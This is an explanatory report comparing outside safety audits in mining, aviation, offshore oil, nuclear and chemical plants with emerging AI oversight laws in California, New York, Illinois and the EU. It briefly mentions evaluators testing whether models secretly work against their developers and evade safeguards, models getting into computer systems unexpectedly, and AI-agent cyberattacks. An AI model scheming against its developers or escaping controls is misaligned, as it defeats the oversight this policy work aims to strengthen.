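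Brazil's federal comptroller fined Vale 86 million reais in 2022 for obstructing the mining regulator by submitting a declaration that the dam was stable when it should have reported that it wasn't. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of misleading investors about the dam's safety, and Vale settled the case for $55.9 million in 2023. Vale also agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais in compensation and repairs. That 2021 settlement doesn't show that Vale pressured its auditors, since a mine owner can be liable for a collapse that nobody foresaw.

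The courts have not decided whether anyone committed homicide. Prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD in 2020, but the case moved from state to federal court and had to start again. An appeals court dismissed the charges against Vale's former chief executive in 2024, and prosecutors appealed. The trial court scheduled hearings for the remaining defendants from February 2026 to May 2027. Vale has denied wrongdoing, and TÜV SÜD says its declarations were lawful and met the standards of the time.

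Experts also disagree about what triggered the collapse. They agree that the tailings liquefied, meaning they suddenly lost their strength and flowed like a liquid. A panel that Vale's lawyers commissioned blamed a gradual loss of strength in the tailings, made worse by heavy rain, and found that the dam's instruments had given no clear warning. Engineers in Barcelona, working for the prosecution, concluded that drilling into the dam had set off the collapse. Under either explanation, the dam's 9% safety margin left little room for anything unexpected.

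The auditors had the evidence and skill to calculate a worrying result. They also had more power than most checkers, because they could stop the mine by refusing to sign. But this meant that an honest refusal would be expensive for their client, and therefore for them.

Brazilian police arrested two TÜV SÜD engineers within days of the collapse. By April 2019, more than 50 mining dams lacked a valid declaration of stability, and the regulator suspended operations at them. Auditors may have become stricter because they now feared prison more than losing a client, as the economic theory would predict. But the regulator had also tightened its requirements that February, which may explain why some of the dams lacked declarations.

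### Why the checkers failed

The table summarizes the evidence for each of the five reasons. "None clear" means the investigations didn't establish a problem of that kind, not that they ruled one out.

| What was missing | Boeing 737 MAX | San Bruno | Oroville | Brumadinho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Delegated staff reported to Boeing managers | None clear in the audits | The owner's views influenced reviewers | Auditors described pressure from Vale |
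| Access | Key FAA engineers didn't know MCAS had changed | PG&E's records were wrong | Inspectors often saw only part of the spillway | None clear |
| Competence | The FAA assigned too few specialists | Auditors missed an implausible record | Reviewers lacked spillway expertise | None clear |
| Scope | Documents didn't assess MCAS as a whole | Older pipes were exempt from pressure tests | Reviews focused on recent changes | None clear |
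| Power | FAA managers overruled their experts | None clear | Nobody pursued FERC's advice on the cracks | Auditors could stop the mine but didn't |

Brumadinho is the only case where a lack of independence comes close to explaining the failure by itself. If the regulator had chosen and paid the auditors there, as the researchers did in Gujarat, the auditors would have had much less reason to sign. The same reform would have done little at San Bruno, where public employees already carried out the audits, and it wouldn't have given Oroville's reviewers an expert on spillways.

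Physical checks could have avoided several of these weaknesses. A high-pressure water test would have tested PG&E's pipe regardless of its records, and drilling through Oroville's spillway could have shown what lay beneath it. The MAX was harder to test because someone first had to think to combine a failed sensor, several alarms and a surprised crew.

Because all four cases are failures, they can't show whether outside review fails more or less often than reliance on the company.

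## Regimes that combine operator and outside checks

An operator knows its plant best but has reasons to overlook faults, so some industries split the checking between operators and outsiders. NERC does this loosely, with a mix of audits and self-certifications. The split is more clearly defined for oil platforms, nuclear plants and chemical plants.

The table compares four of these regimes. In the nuclear column, INPO is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies created to review one another, and the NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.

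| | UK offshore safety case | US offshore audit | US nuclear peer review | US chemical audit after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | The operator writes the safety case | The operator writes the safety program | INPO writes the criteria and the evaluation | The company writes the safety plan |
| Who checks | An independent verifier, then the regulator | An outside lead auditor, who may use operator staff | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | An outside auditor |
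| Who pays | The operator | The operator | The nuclear companies | The company |
| Who sees the result | The operator, the regulator and workers' representatives | The operator and the regulator | Company executives, and NRC staff in confidence | The company, its board, and the EPA on request |
| Who can stop operation | The regulator | The regulator | The NRC, but not INPO | The EPA or a court, but not the auditor |

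In all four, the operator pays for the outside check, and the verifier, auditor or visiting engineer can't stop the plant.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On July 6, 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump when another one failed. Fuel leaked past the plate and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people.

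Outsiders had checked Piper Alpha regularly. British law required every platform to have a "certificate of fitness" from one of several private bodies, such as Lloyd's Register, which surveyed its structure and equipment. But a platform could pass this survey and still have a crew that didn't tell the next shift about a missing valve. The Department of Energy also sent inspectors, and a minister told Parliament that their findings had led the government to successfully prosecute the platform's operator, Occidental (Hansard, 1990).

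Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, accepted that inspectors could look at only a sample, but he thought their visits were too superficial to test how Occidental managed safety. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported his finding that the results of inspections in June 1987 and June 1988, the second only weeks before the fire, were in "striking contrast" with the evidence he heard.

According to Barrell (1992), the government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. Under regulations adopted in 1992, the operator must write a safety case for each platform, and the regulator must accept it before the platform can operate. The government also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

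Suppose the operator claims in its safety case that the crew could survive in the platform's living quarters for an hour during a gas fire. It has to support this claim, perhaps by calculating how hot the walls would get and showing that dampers in the ventilation ducts would shut out the smoke. The dampers are then "safety-critical elements", equipment whose failure could cause a major accident or make one worse. The operator sets a standard for them, such as closing within a few seconds of a gas alarm. An independent verifier checks that the standard is suitable and may watch a test to see whether the dampers meet it.

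The verifier's role dates from 1996. Cullen had been willing to keep the certificates of fitness, but the government replaced them with this more targeted check, as HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* explains. The operator chooses and pays the verifier, who can work for the same company if they are separate enough from the people responsible for the equipment. The verifier can record doubts, but only HSE can order the operator to stop.

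The evidence that this made platforms safer is favorable but weak. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* was positive overall but acknowledged other influences, including the industry's own efforts after Piper Alpha. HSE's offshore division ran the new regime and also wrote the analysis of the regime's effect on risk. No group of platforms had stayed under the old system, so the later study of verification compared verification with what might have happened if the old certificates had continued.

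### The Nimrod Review

The strongest criticism of safety cases followed a military accident. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, which designers had placed dangerously close to the fuel system decades earlier. The aircraft's recent safety case should have identified the danger.

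The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drafted most of the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, and a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it. The defense technology company QinetiQ was their independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that all three had failed. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes him calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

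BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and didn't tell the ministry how much work remained when it handed over its reports. The ministry's team then wrongly rated the risk of a fire at the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ let the work through without reading BAE's reports. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, and the review said this should have been a "wake up call", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

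Bruxelles2 (2009) quotes Haddon-Cave's main explanation that everyone assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a matter of filling in forms. Safety cases carry this risk because an author who sets out to show that something is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. An independent adviser is supposed to look for evidence that it is unsafe, but QinetiQ did very little checking of any kind.

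Haddon-Cave proposed calling the documents "risk cases", so that authors would start from what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who use them. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists six such principles, including "home-grown" and "document-lite". In December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases (*Nimrod Review*, 2009). According to *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (UK MAA, 2014), a presentation by the new authority, the authority began work in April 2010, and the government rejected four proposals, including the name "risk cases".

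The civilian offshore regime already had a protection that the Nimrod lacked, because HSE neither writes a platform's safety case nor operates the platform, and it can refuse to accept the case. The Ministry of Defence helped write the Nimrod's safety case, owned the aircraft and judged the result. But HSE's assessors read a document written by someone else, so they too can miss a hazard that the operator left out. Some AI developers now also write safety cases.

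### American offshore audits after Deepwater Horizon

The United States chose audits instead of safety cases for its offshore industry. In 1990, an expert panel warned that detailed federal rules gave oil companies a "compliance mentality", in which they met the rules without looking for other dangers. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, then drafted a safety management standard, and from 1994 the government encouraged companies to follow it. The standard became mandatory only after April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a major oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

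That October, the government made the whole standard compulsory. At first, companies could have their own qualified employees do the audits, according to the National Academies' *Role of BSEE in Evaluating SEMS Programs*. In 2013, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the new offshore safety regulator, began requiring audits by accredited outside firms.

eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, the text of the current rule, requires an audit every three years. The lead auditor can have no affiliation with the operator, but the rest of the team may be the operator's own staff. This gives the auditor people who know the equipment, though it may also give junior employees the awkward job of criticizing their managers. The operator sends BSEE its audit plan at least 30 days in advance, and BSEE can change which platforms the auditors visit, so the operator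 can't simply show them its best ones. BSEE must receive the findings and a plan for correcting them within 60 days of the audit.

BSEE can fine an operator or begin proceedings to disqualify it. If a correction plan is poor, the audit rule lets BSEE shut down operations only for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, but other rules let its inspectors shut down unsafe equipment anywhere.

The auditors are more independent of the operator than of the industry. The presidential commission on the spill recommended that oil companies create a safety institute like INPO, and warned against using the American Petroleum Institute because it lobbies for them. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute anyway. BSEE later recognized the center as a body that could accredit the auditors operators hire, and the audit rule also relies on standards the center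 wrote.

BSEE (2024) analyzed the fourth round of audits and found that twelve elements of the safety programs had improved, but that some deficiencies were about as common as in earlier rounds, which it called "stalled progress". Auditors rarely looked at well abandonment and several other operations on existing wells, although the rule covers them. BSEE reports that injury and incident rates have generally fallen since 2010, but the government also tightened its drilling rules after the spill, so the audits may not be the reason.

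### Why nuclear companies obey their peers

INPO, the model for the commission's proposal, began work in 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident had made every nuclear company in the country look dangerous. According to the NRC, the companies recognized that one company's actions could affect all the others, and they gave INPO enough authority to press individual members to change.

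About every two years, INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants spend around two weeks at each plant. They watch operators at work, review maintenance and question managers, then compare what they see with INPO's criteria. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It gives the report to the company's senior executives and doesn't publish it.

Companies have reasons to take INPO's ratings seriously even though the ratings are private. INPO has shown chief executives one another's ratings at closed meetings, where a poor rating is embarrassing. The other executives have good reason to care, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public or the government against all of them. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when setting premiums. The companies own that insurer and share its losses, so a badly run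 plant costs its competitors money.

Confidentiality may make staff more candid, but it prevents people who live near a nuclear plant from judging whether the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was too lenient. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could keep secret the reports that INPO gave it voluntarily, partly because INPO might otherwise stop providing them.

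The NRC therefore has its own inspectors at every plant, publishes its own assessments, and increases its inspections when performance declines. The NRC (2012) said that 99 of the country's 104 reactors were performing at a high level. Its inspectors are on site all year, so they can follow up a problem that INPO's visitors wouldn't see again for two years. The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down, which INPO can't.

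The clearest case for keeping that power is Peach Bottom, another nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized its management for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987, the NRC ordered the reactors shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then judged the company's recovery plan inadequate, and the pressure helped force out the company's top executives.

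Two sets of reviewers can both miss a fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage, and the NRC had let the company postpone an inspection of the lid by several weeks.

The regulator may also leave too much to the peer reviewers. In 1991, the GAO, Congress's audit office, examined a concern that the NRC might be using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight. INPO has good reasons to prevent a disaster but fewer to tell the public how close a plant came to one. And since every American nuclear company belongs to INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members to see how much safety it has added.

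### Fukushima's dependent regulator

Japan also had a state inspectorate, but it was close to the industry and served under the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed a ten-member commission to investigate. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission held 900 hours of hearings and found "regulatory capture" between the regulator and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

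The commission found that the regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulator knew that TEPCO hadn't prepared for this but didn't make it prepare. Earlier, Japanese regulators had decided that nuclear companies didn't need to plan for a long power loss, and had asked the companies to write the justification. According to Mother Jones' *Fukushima a "Manmade" Nuclear Betrayal* (2012), the commission concluded that regulators either deliberately postponed safety measures or put their own organizations' interests before the public's.

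Other investigations supported the parliamentary inquiry's view. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares four investigations whose sponsors distrusted one another and finds that they mostly agreed that regulatory oversight was weak, although TEPCO's report differed on some points. This agreement makes it less likely that one commission simply wanted a scapegoat. It doesn't establish that an independent regulator would have demanded enough protection in time, but such a regulator would at least have had less reason to ask the companies to justify its own decision.

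The American arrangement depends on the NRC being willing to use its powers when peer pressure fails. Japan's regulator had inspectors and legal authority, but they accomplished little while it deferred to TEPCO. In 2012, Japan replaced that agency with one outside the ministry, and the industry created a new peer-review body modeled partly on INPO.

### Audits that follow an accident

The EPA has tried to use outside auditors more cheaply by sending them only to chemical plants that have already had an accident. Its Risk Management Program covers nearly 12,000 sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Each company writes its own plan for preventing and responding to releases and audits its compliance every three years, normally with its own staff.

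EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024) changed the audit requirements for plants that have a reportable accident. An outside auditor who met tests of competence and independence would have to conduct the next audit, though the auditor could lead a team that included plant staff. The company would choose and pay the auditor, respond to the findings and give the report to its board. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, explains that the plant would also have to investigate the accident's underlying causes.

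The EPA had adopted a similar requirement in 2017 and repealed it two years later. Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA final rule amends chemical plant risk management requirements* reports that the head of a refiners' association called the earlier version "the definition of a midnight rule", meaning one rushed through by an outgoing administration. Companies have also objected that outside audits are expensive, that few auditors know each kind of plant well, and that existing rules already require audits. When the agency repealed the requirement, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) argued for improving performance at some plants instead of imposing new duties more widely.

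That argument fits a universal audit better than one limited to plants with accidents. The stronger objection is that accidents were already becoming less common. JD Supra's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports that they fell 45%, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and that the EPA now cites this as evidence that the older rules were working. Accidents can therefore fall without compulsory outside audits, though the figures don't show whether such audits would have prevented some of the 81.

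An audit triggered by an accident also comes too late to prevent the first one. Even if all 81 accidents in 2023 had occurred at different plants, the rule would have required audits at fewer than 1% of the sites in the program. This keeps costs down and concentrates audits on plants with a demonstrated problem, but dangerous plants that have not yet had an accident go unaudited.

Comparing accidents before and after these audits can also easily overstate their benefit. Suppose 1,000 plants are equally safe and each has a 5% chance of an accident every year. About 50 will have one this year, and all 50 will get an outside audit. Even if the audits accomplish nothing, only two or three of those plants should have another accident next year, so a regulator would see accidents at the audited plants fall by about 95%.

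In February 2026, the EPA proposed either abolishing the third-party audits or requiring them only at plants with two accidents in five years and ending that requirement after ten years. The public comment period had closed by August, and Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final rule later in the year. The EPA repealed the 2017 version of the audit requirement before its compliance deadline. Plants don't have to comply with the 2024 version until May 2027, so if the agency abolishes the audits before then, it will have adopted and withdrawn the requirement twice without any plant having had to carry out an audit under it.

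## What AI law leaves to developers and what it sends to auditors

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, to let an outsider audit how it handles catastrophic risks. Developers in California must write, publish and follow their own safety rules. Illinois will require annual independent audits starting in 2028.

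The table compares five arrangements. SB 53 is California's main law on frontier developers, while AB 1405 and SB 813 are its laws on AI auditors. The November proposals come from a California state report and aren't law. The last column covers AI that protects electricity supplies in the European Union.

| | SB 53 | Voluntary audit under AB 1405 and SB 813 | California's November proposals | OpenAI's agreements with evaluators | EU rule for AI in electricity supply |
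|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the check covers | The developer's own safety framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | State safety standards | Alignment, monitoring and safeguards | Quality system and technical documents |
| Who checks | The developer | A registered auditor | A licensed assessor | Four outside organizations | The company that supplies the AI |
| Who chooses the checker | The developer | The developer | Possibly the state | OpenAI | The supplier |
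| Who sees the findings | The public sees the framework, and the state sees summaries of some risk assessments | The developer | The developer and the state | OpenAI, and the public in part | The supplier, and authorities on request |
| What follows a bad finding | A fine if the developer broke the law | Nothing automatic | Possible court orders | OpenAI decides | The supplier must fix the system before selling it |

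### Rules that developers write for themselves

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

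The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks, and when the developer releases a new frontier model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. But the developer doesn't have to hire outside evaluators. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns.

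According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise. It also gives government bodies some means of verifying the companies' claims. Downer gives a similar reason for aviation regulators' reliance on manufacturers.

AI law so far sends little to auditors. *CA SB53* (LegiScan) requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so outsiders can't check them.

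SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or about whether a developer follows its framework, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the largest developers earn many times more. By Becker's reasoning, the fine alone would deter only violations that gain a developer little, although a public lawsuit could cost it much more in lost customers and investors.

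A developer that promises little in its framework has little to comply with. Like AI developers, PG&E wrote its own pipeline safety plan, and the plan's errors mattered more than whether PG&E followed it. But detailed government rules for AI could go out of date within months, and publishing the frameworks at least lets researchers compare developers' promises.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. But Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law defines these incidents narrowly. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for a wider definition that would include incidents like that summer's cyberattacks by AI agents.

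New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the same model and doesn't require outside audits. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office inside New York's financial regulator to oversee the developers, which could give the state the in-house expertise to question what they submit.

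### The audits Illinois will require

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together because all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315 adds the annual independent audit that California dropped.

An annual audit is more frequent than the three-year audits of major grid operators and American offshore platforms. But a transmission line changes slowly, while a frontier developer may release several models between audits. The auditor could spend weeks examining safeguards on a model the company has already replaced. Auditing the process the company uses for every model would avoid that problem, but the auditor could end up reviewing paperwork instead of the safeguards themselves.

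The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, which argues for such audits, compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. Accountants use standards their profession has developed over about a century, and two competent firms should reach similar conclusions about the same accounts. AI auditors have no equivalent standards yet, so a developer could pass one honest firm's audit and fail another's.

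California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The state's legislators had earlier refused to require independent audits for AI models that might cause a catastrophe.

### California regulates the auditors first

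California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. The two laws regulate auditors, but neither requires an AI company to have an audit. SB 813 says so expressly in the text published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and will eventually make it illegal to sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier in which the state designates auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations".

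A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined it as an assessment of whether the AI itself met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. Under the current definition, an auditor can complete a covered audit by examining how a developer manages risk, without testing a model. Much of state law requires a frontier developer to follow the framework it wrote for itself.

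The company chooses and pays its auditor. SB 813 allows a verification organization to accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but the auditor may still favor the company in the hope of being hired again, which was the subtler problem in Gujarat's audits and at Brumadinho.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists several other protections in the law. Auditors can't examine systems they helped build, and they can't audit work for which they had significant responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. They also can't seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for a year afterward, but the final law lets them accept one as soon as the audit ends.

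The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must describe any serious gaps in the evidence or access they had, which is useful because a reader would then know if the developer had refused to show the auditor its training data. But the report's main reader is the developer itself.

California's Government Operations Agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint and remove the auditor from the registry, but it doesn't have to repeat any of the auditor's work. A developer that receives an overly lenient report has no reason to complain, and hardly anyone else will see the report, so the state would probably have to rely on whistleblowers at the audit firm, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation.

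A company may pay for an audit it doesn't need because the law offers some help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the company's audit under SB 813's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm's summary of the two laws on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor but says the phrase's exact meaning is unclear.

The first version of this proposal would have given certified developers a complete defense to some lawsuits. A later draft replaced that defense with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Stronger legal protection would have persuaded more developers to seek audits, but it would also have made a lenient auditor more valuable to them.

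### When the registry opens

Published accounts give different dates for California's auditor registry, partly because Newsom moved the deadline nine days after signing the law. Mondaq's summary gives May 1, 2027 in one place and December 1, 2027 in another.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* requires the state to publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. The state must also open the registry by December 1, 2027, instead of the January 1, 2029 deadline in AB 1405.

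The order didn't change the date when registration becomes compulsory, January 1, 2029. For about 13 months before then, registered and unregistered auditors will be able to sell the same audits, so a developer that wants an outside opinion can choose an auditor who hasn't accepted the new rules.

### What California's November report proposes

The same order called for recommendations on stronger laws, including on whether evaluators should work inside developers' offices. The Government Operations Agency produced the recommendations with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The state published them on November 16, 2026, as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report.

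Under these proposals, the state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency instead of letting each developer write its own. Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says they would check training, development and deployment. These checks would catch problems that arise while a company uses a model internally, before it sells anything.

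The verification organizations would give the state their unredacted findings, which is perhaps the most important difference from AB 1405. A developer couldn't hide a bad report from the state, and officials could compare findings across companies. The state could also revoke the license of a verification organization that lacked independence or skill.

The recommendation on who chooses the auditor is more cautious. According to CalMatters, it is that the state should "consider" having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer hire them directly. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had told a California Senate hearing that evaluators felt "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assignment by the state would address this pressure, but CalMatters' list of the recommendations doesn't include the back-checks that Gujarat used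 alongside assignment.

The state's report also proposes funding public computing facilities with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The surcharge would discourage developers from buying more auditing if they could choose how much to buy. Compulsory audits would reduce that problem, although developers might still press for shorter ones.

According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, developers would have to prove that they met the standards, and a court could stop any that failed to do so from developing further models. The state could order an immediate shutdown if it had strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court. Companies would have to report most serious incidents within 48 hours.

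Wiblin is campaigning for the plan but acknowledges that none of it is law. The Legislature wasn't due to return until December 7. Newsom supports the proposals. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to pursue standards, independent verification, better incident reporting and shutdown powers.

Even if legislators agree, a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. With a two-thirds vote in both houses, they could bring it into force immediately. A law passed by a simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every major developer in depth, so a quick start could mean shallow audits.

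### The federal bill and the White House accord

Congress has not passed the Frontier Act, a federal bill on advanced AI, and the federal government has relied on voluntary promises instead. Wiblin doubts that supporters of rules as strong as California's have the votes to overcome a presidential veto.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to strengthen their internal controls and have an outside auditor check them, but the accord is not enforceable in court.

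Officials and the companies met again on December 3. The only detailed account, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also promised to announce by December 31 a timetable for technical controls that would stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

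The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. Until those standards exist, the auditors may have little to check beyond each company's own policies. The auditors could also help write the standards, which would use their expertise but leave them judging companies against rules they had negotiated with those companies.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

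Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to hosting outside evaluators inside its laboratories, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. OpenAI has since taken a concrete step. In November, it announced agreements with four organizations, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- *Apollo Research* will study whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
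- *METR* will assess alignment, meaning whether a model does what it should, and the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward.
- *Transluce* will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- *Goodfire* will analyze models during training to help find and fix problems.

Depending on the task, these evaluators can see partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. This gives them much more information than the FAA's certification engineers had about Boeing's MCAS software, or than an auditor could get from a published framework. The four organizations also examine different evidence, so they are less likely to miss the same problems.

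OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed on the subjects with them. It called these engagements only a first phase. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish its findings. Its role is closer to that of a specialist consultant than an auditor. OpenAI linked all this work to its promises under the White House accord, but none of the evaluators can stop a release.

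The evaluators had not yet reported when OpenAI announced the agreements. Their reports will be a better test of the arrangement than the list of what each evaluator may see, especially if an evaluator finds something that would delay a profitable model. Evidence that Anthropic has carried out its own pledge is harder to find.

### Europe's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with making weapons or loss of control over the AI. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Developers who don't sign the code must still meet their duties under the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

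Developers that follow the code's safety chapter must test their models themselves and also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test them. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if an early search turned up no qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call for applicants lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search.

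The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators exist. But the developer runs the search and chooses the evaluator, and it could benefit from describing the job so that nobody suitable applies.

Findings are more likely to reach a regulator in Europe than under California's current laws. The developer must report its evaluations to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53.

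### AI that protects the electricity supply

The AI Act treats AI used in power grids differently from frontier models. An AI system is "high-risk" if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Under the act, such components directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them.

Software that reads the moisture level in a transformer's oil and disconnects the transformer before it can catch fire would probably count as a safety component, because the transformer can run without the software. Software that continuously controls a grid's voltage might fall outside the definition if the grid couldn't operate without it, even though the software's failure could cause a blackout.

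Under Article 43, the supplier of the transformer software assesses it without an outside body, which is almost pure self-certification. The supplier checks that its quality management system meets the act's requirements, compares its technical documents with the rules on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, and confirms that it designed the software as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark to tell buyers that the product meets EU rules.

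A supplier can also decide that its software isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must keep a written explanation of that decision, but a supplier that judged its software too favorably could avoid even the self-assessment unless a national authority asked to see the explanation.

The act's drafters justified this by citing certifiers' limited experience with AI. They expected suppliers to do most assessments themselves, at least at first, with remote biometric identification and similar systems as the main exception. The Commission can later require outside assessment for electricity and other high-risk uses, after considering whether there are enough capable assessors. The concern is reasonable, because an assessor who doesn't understand the software may approve it without adding useful scrutiny.

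National authorities can demand the supplier's documents and, in some circumstances, its source code. They can fine a supplier up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million for breaking the rules. A supplier must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the software. But the procedure doesn't include routine inspection before sale, so a grid operator that buys the software would have to arrange any independent test itself.

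The EU postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, so none of them applied yet in December 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, the new date is August 2, 2028. These products follow the assessment procedures in those laws, and some of the procedures involve an outside body.

Software already on the market when the rules take effect will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. The supplier of the transformer software could sell it in November 2027 without even completing the self-assessment, and a grid operator could still rely on the same version years later.

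## Investigations of the 2026 AI incidents

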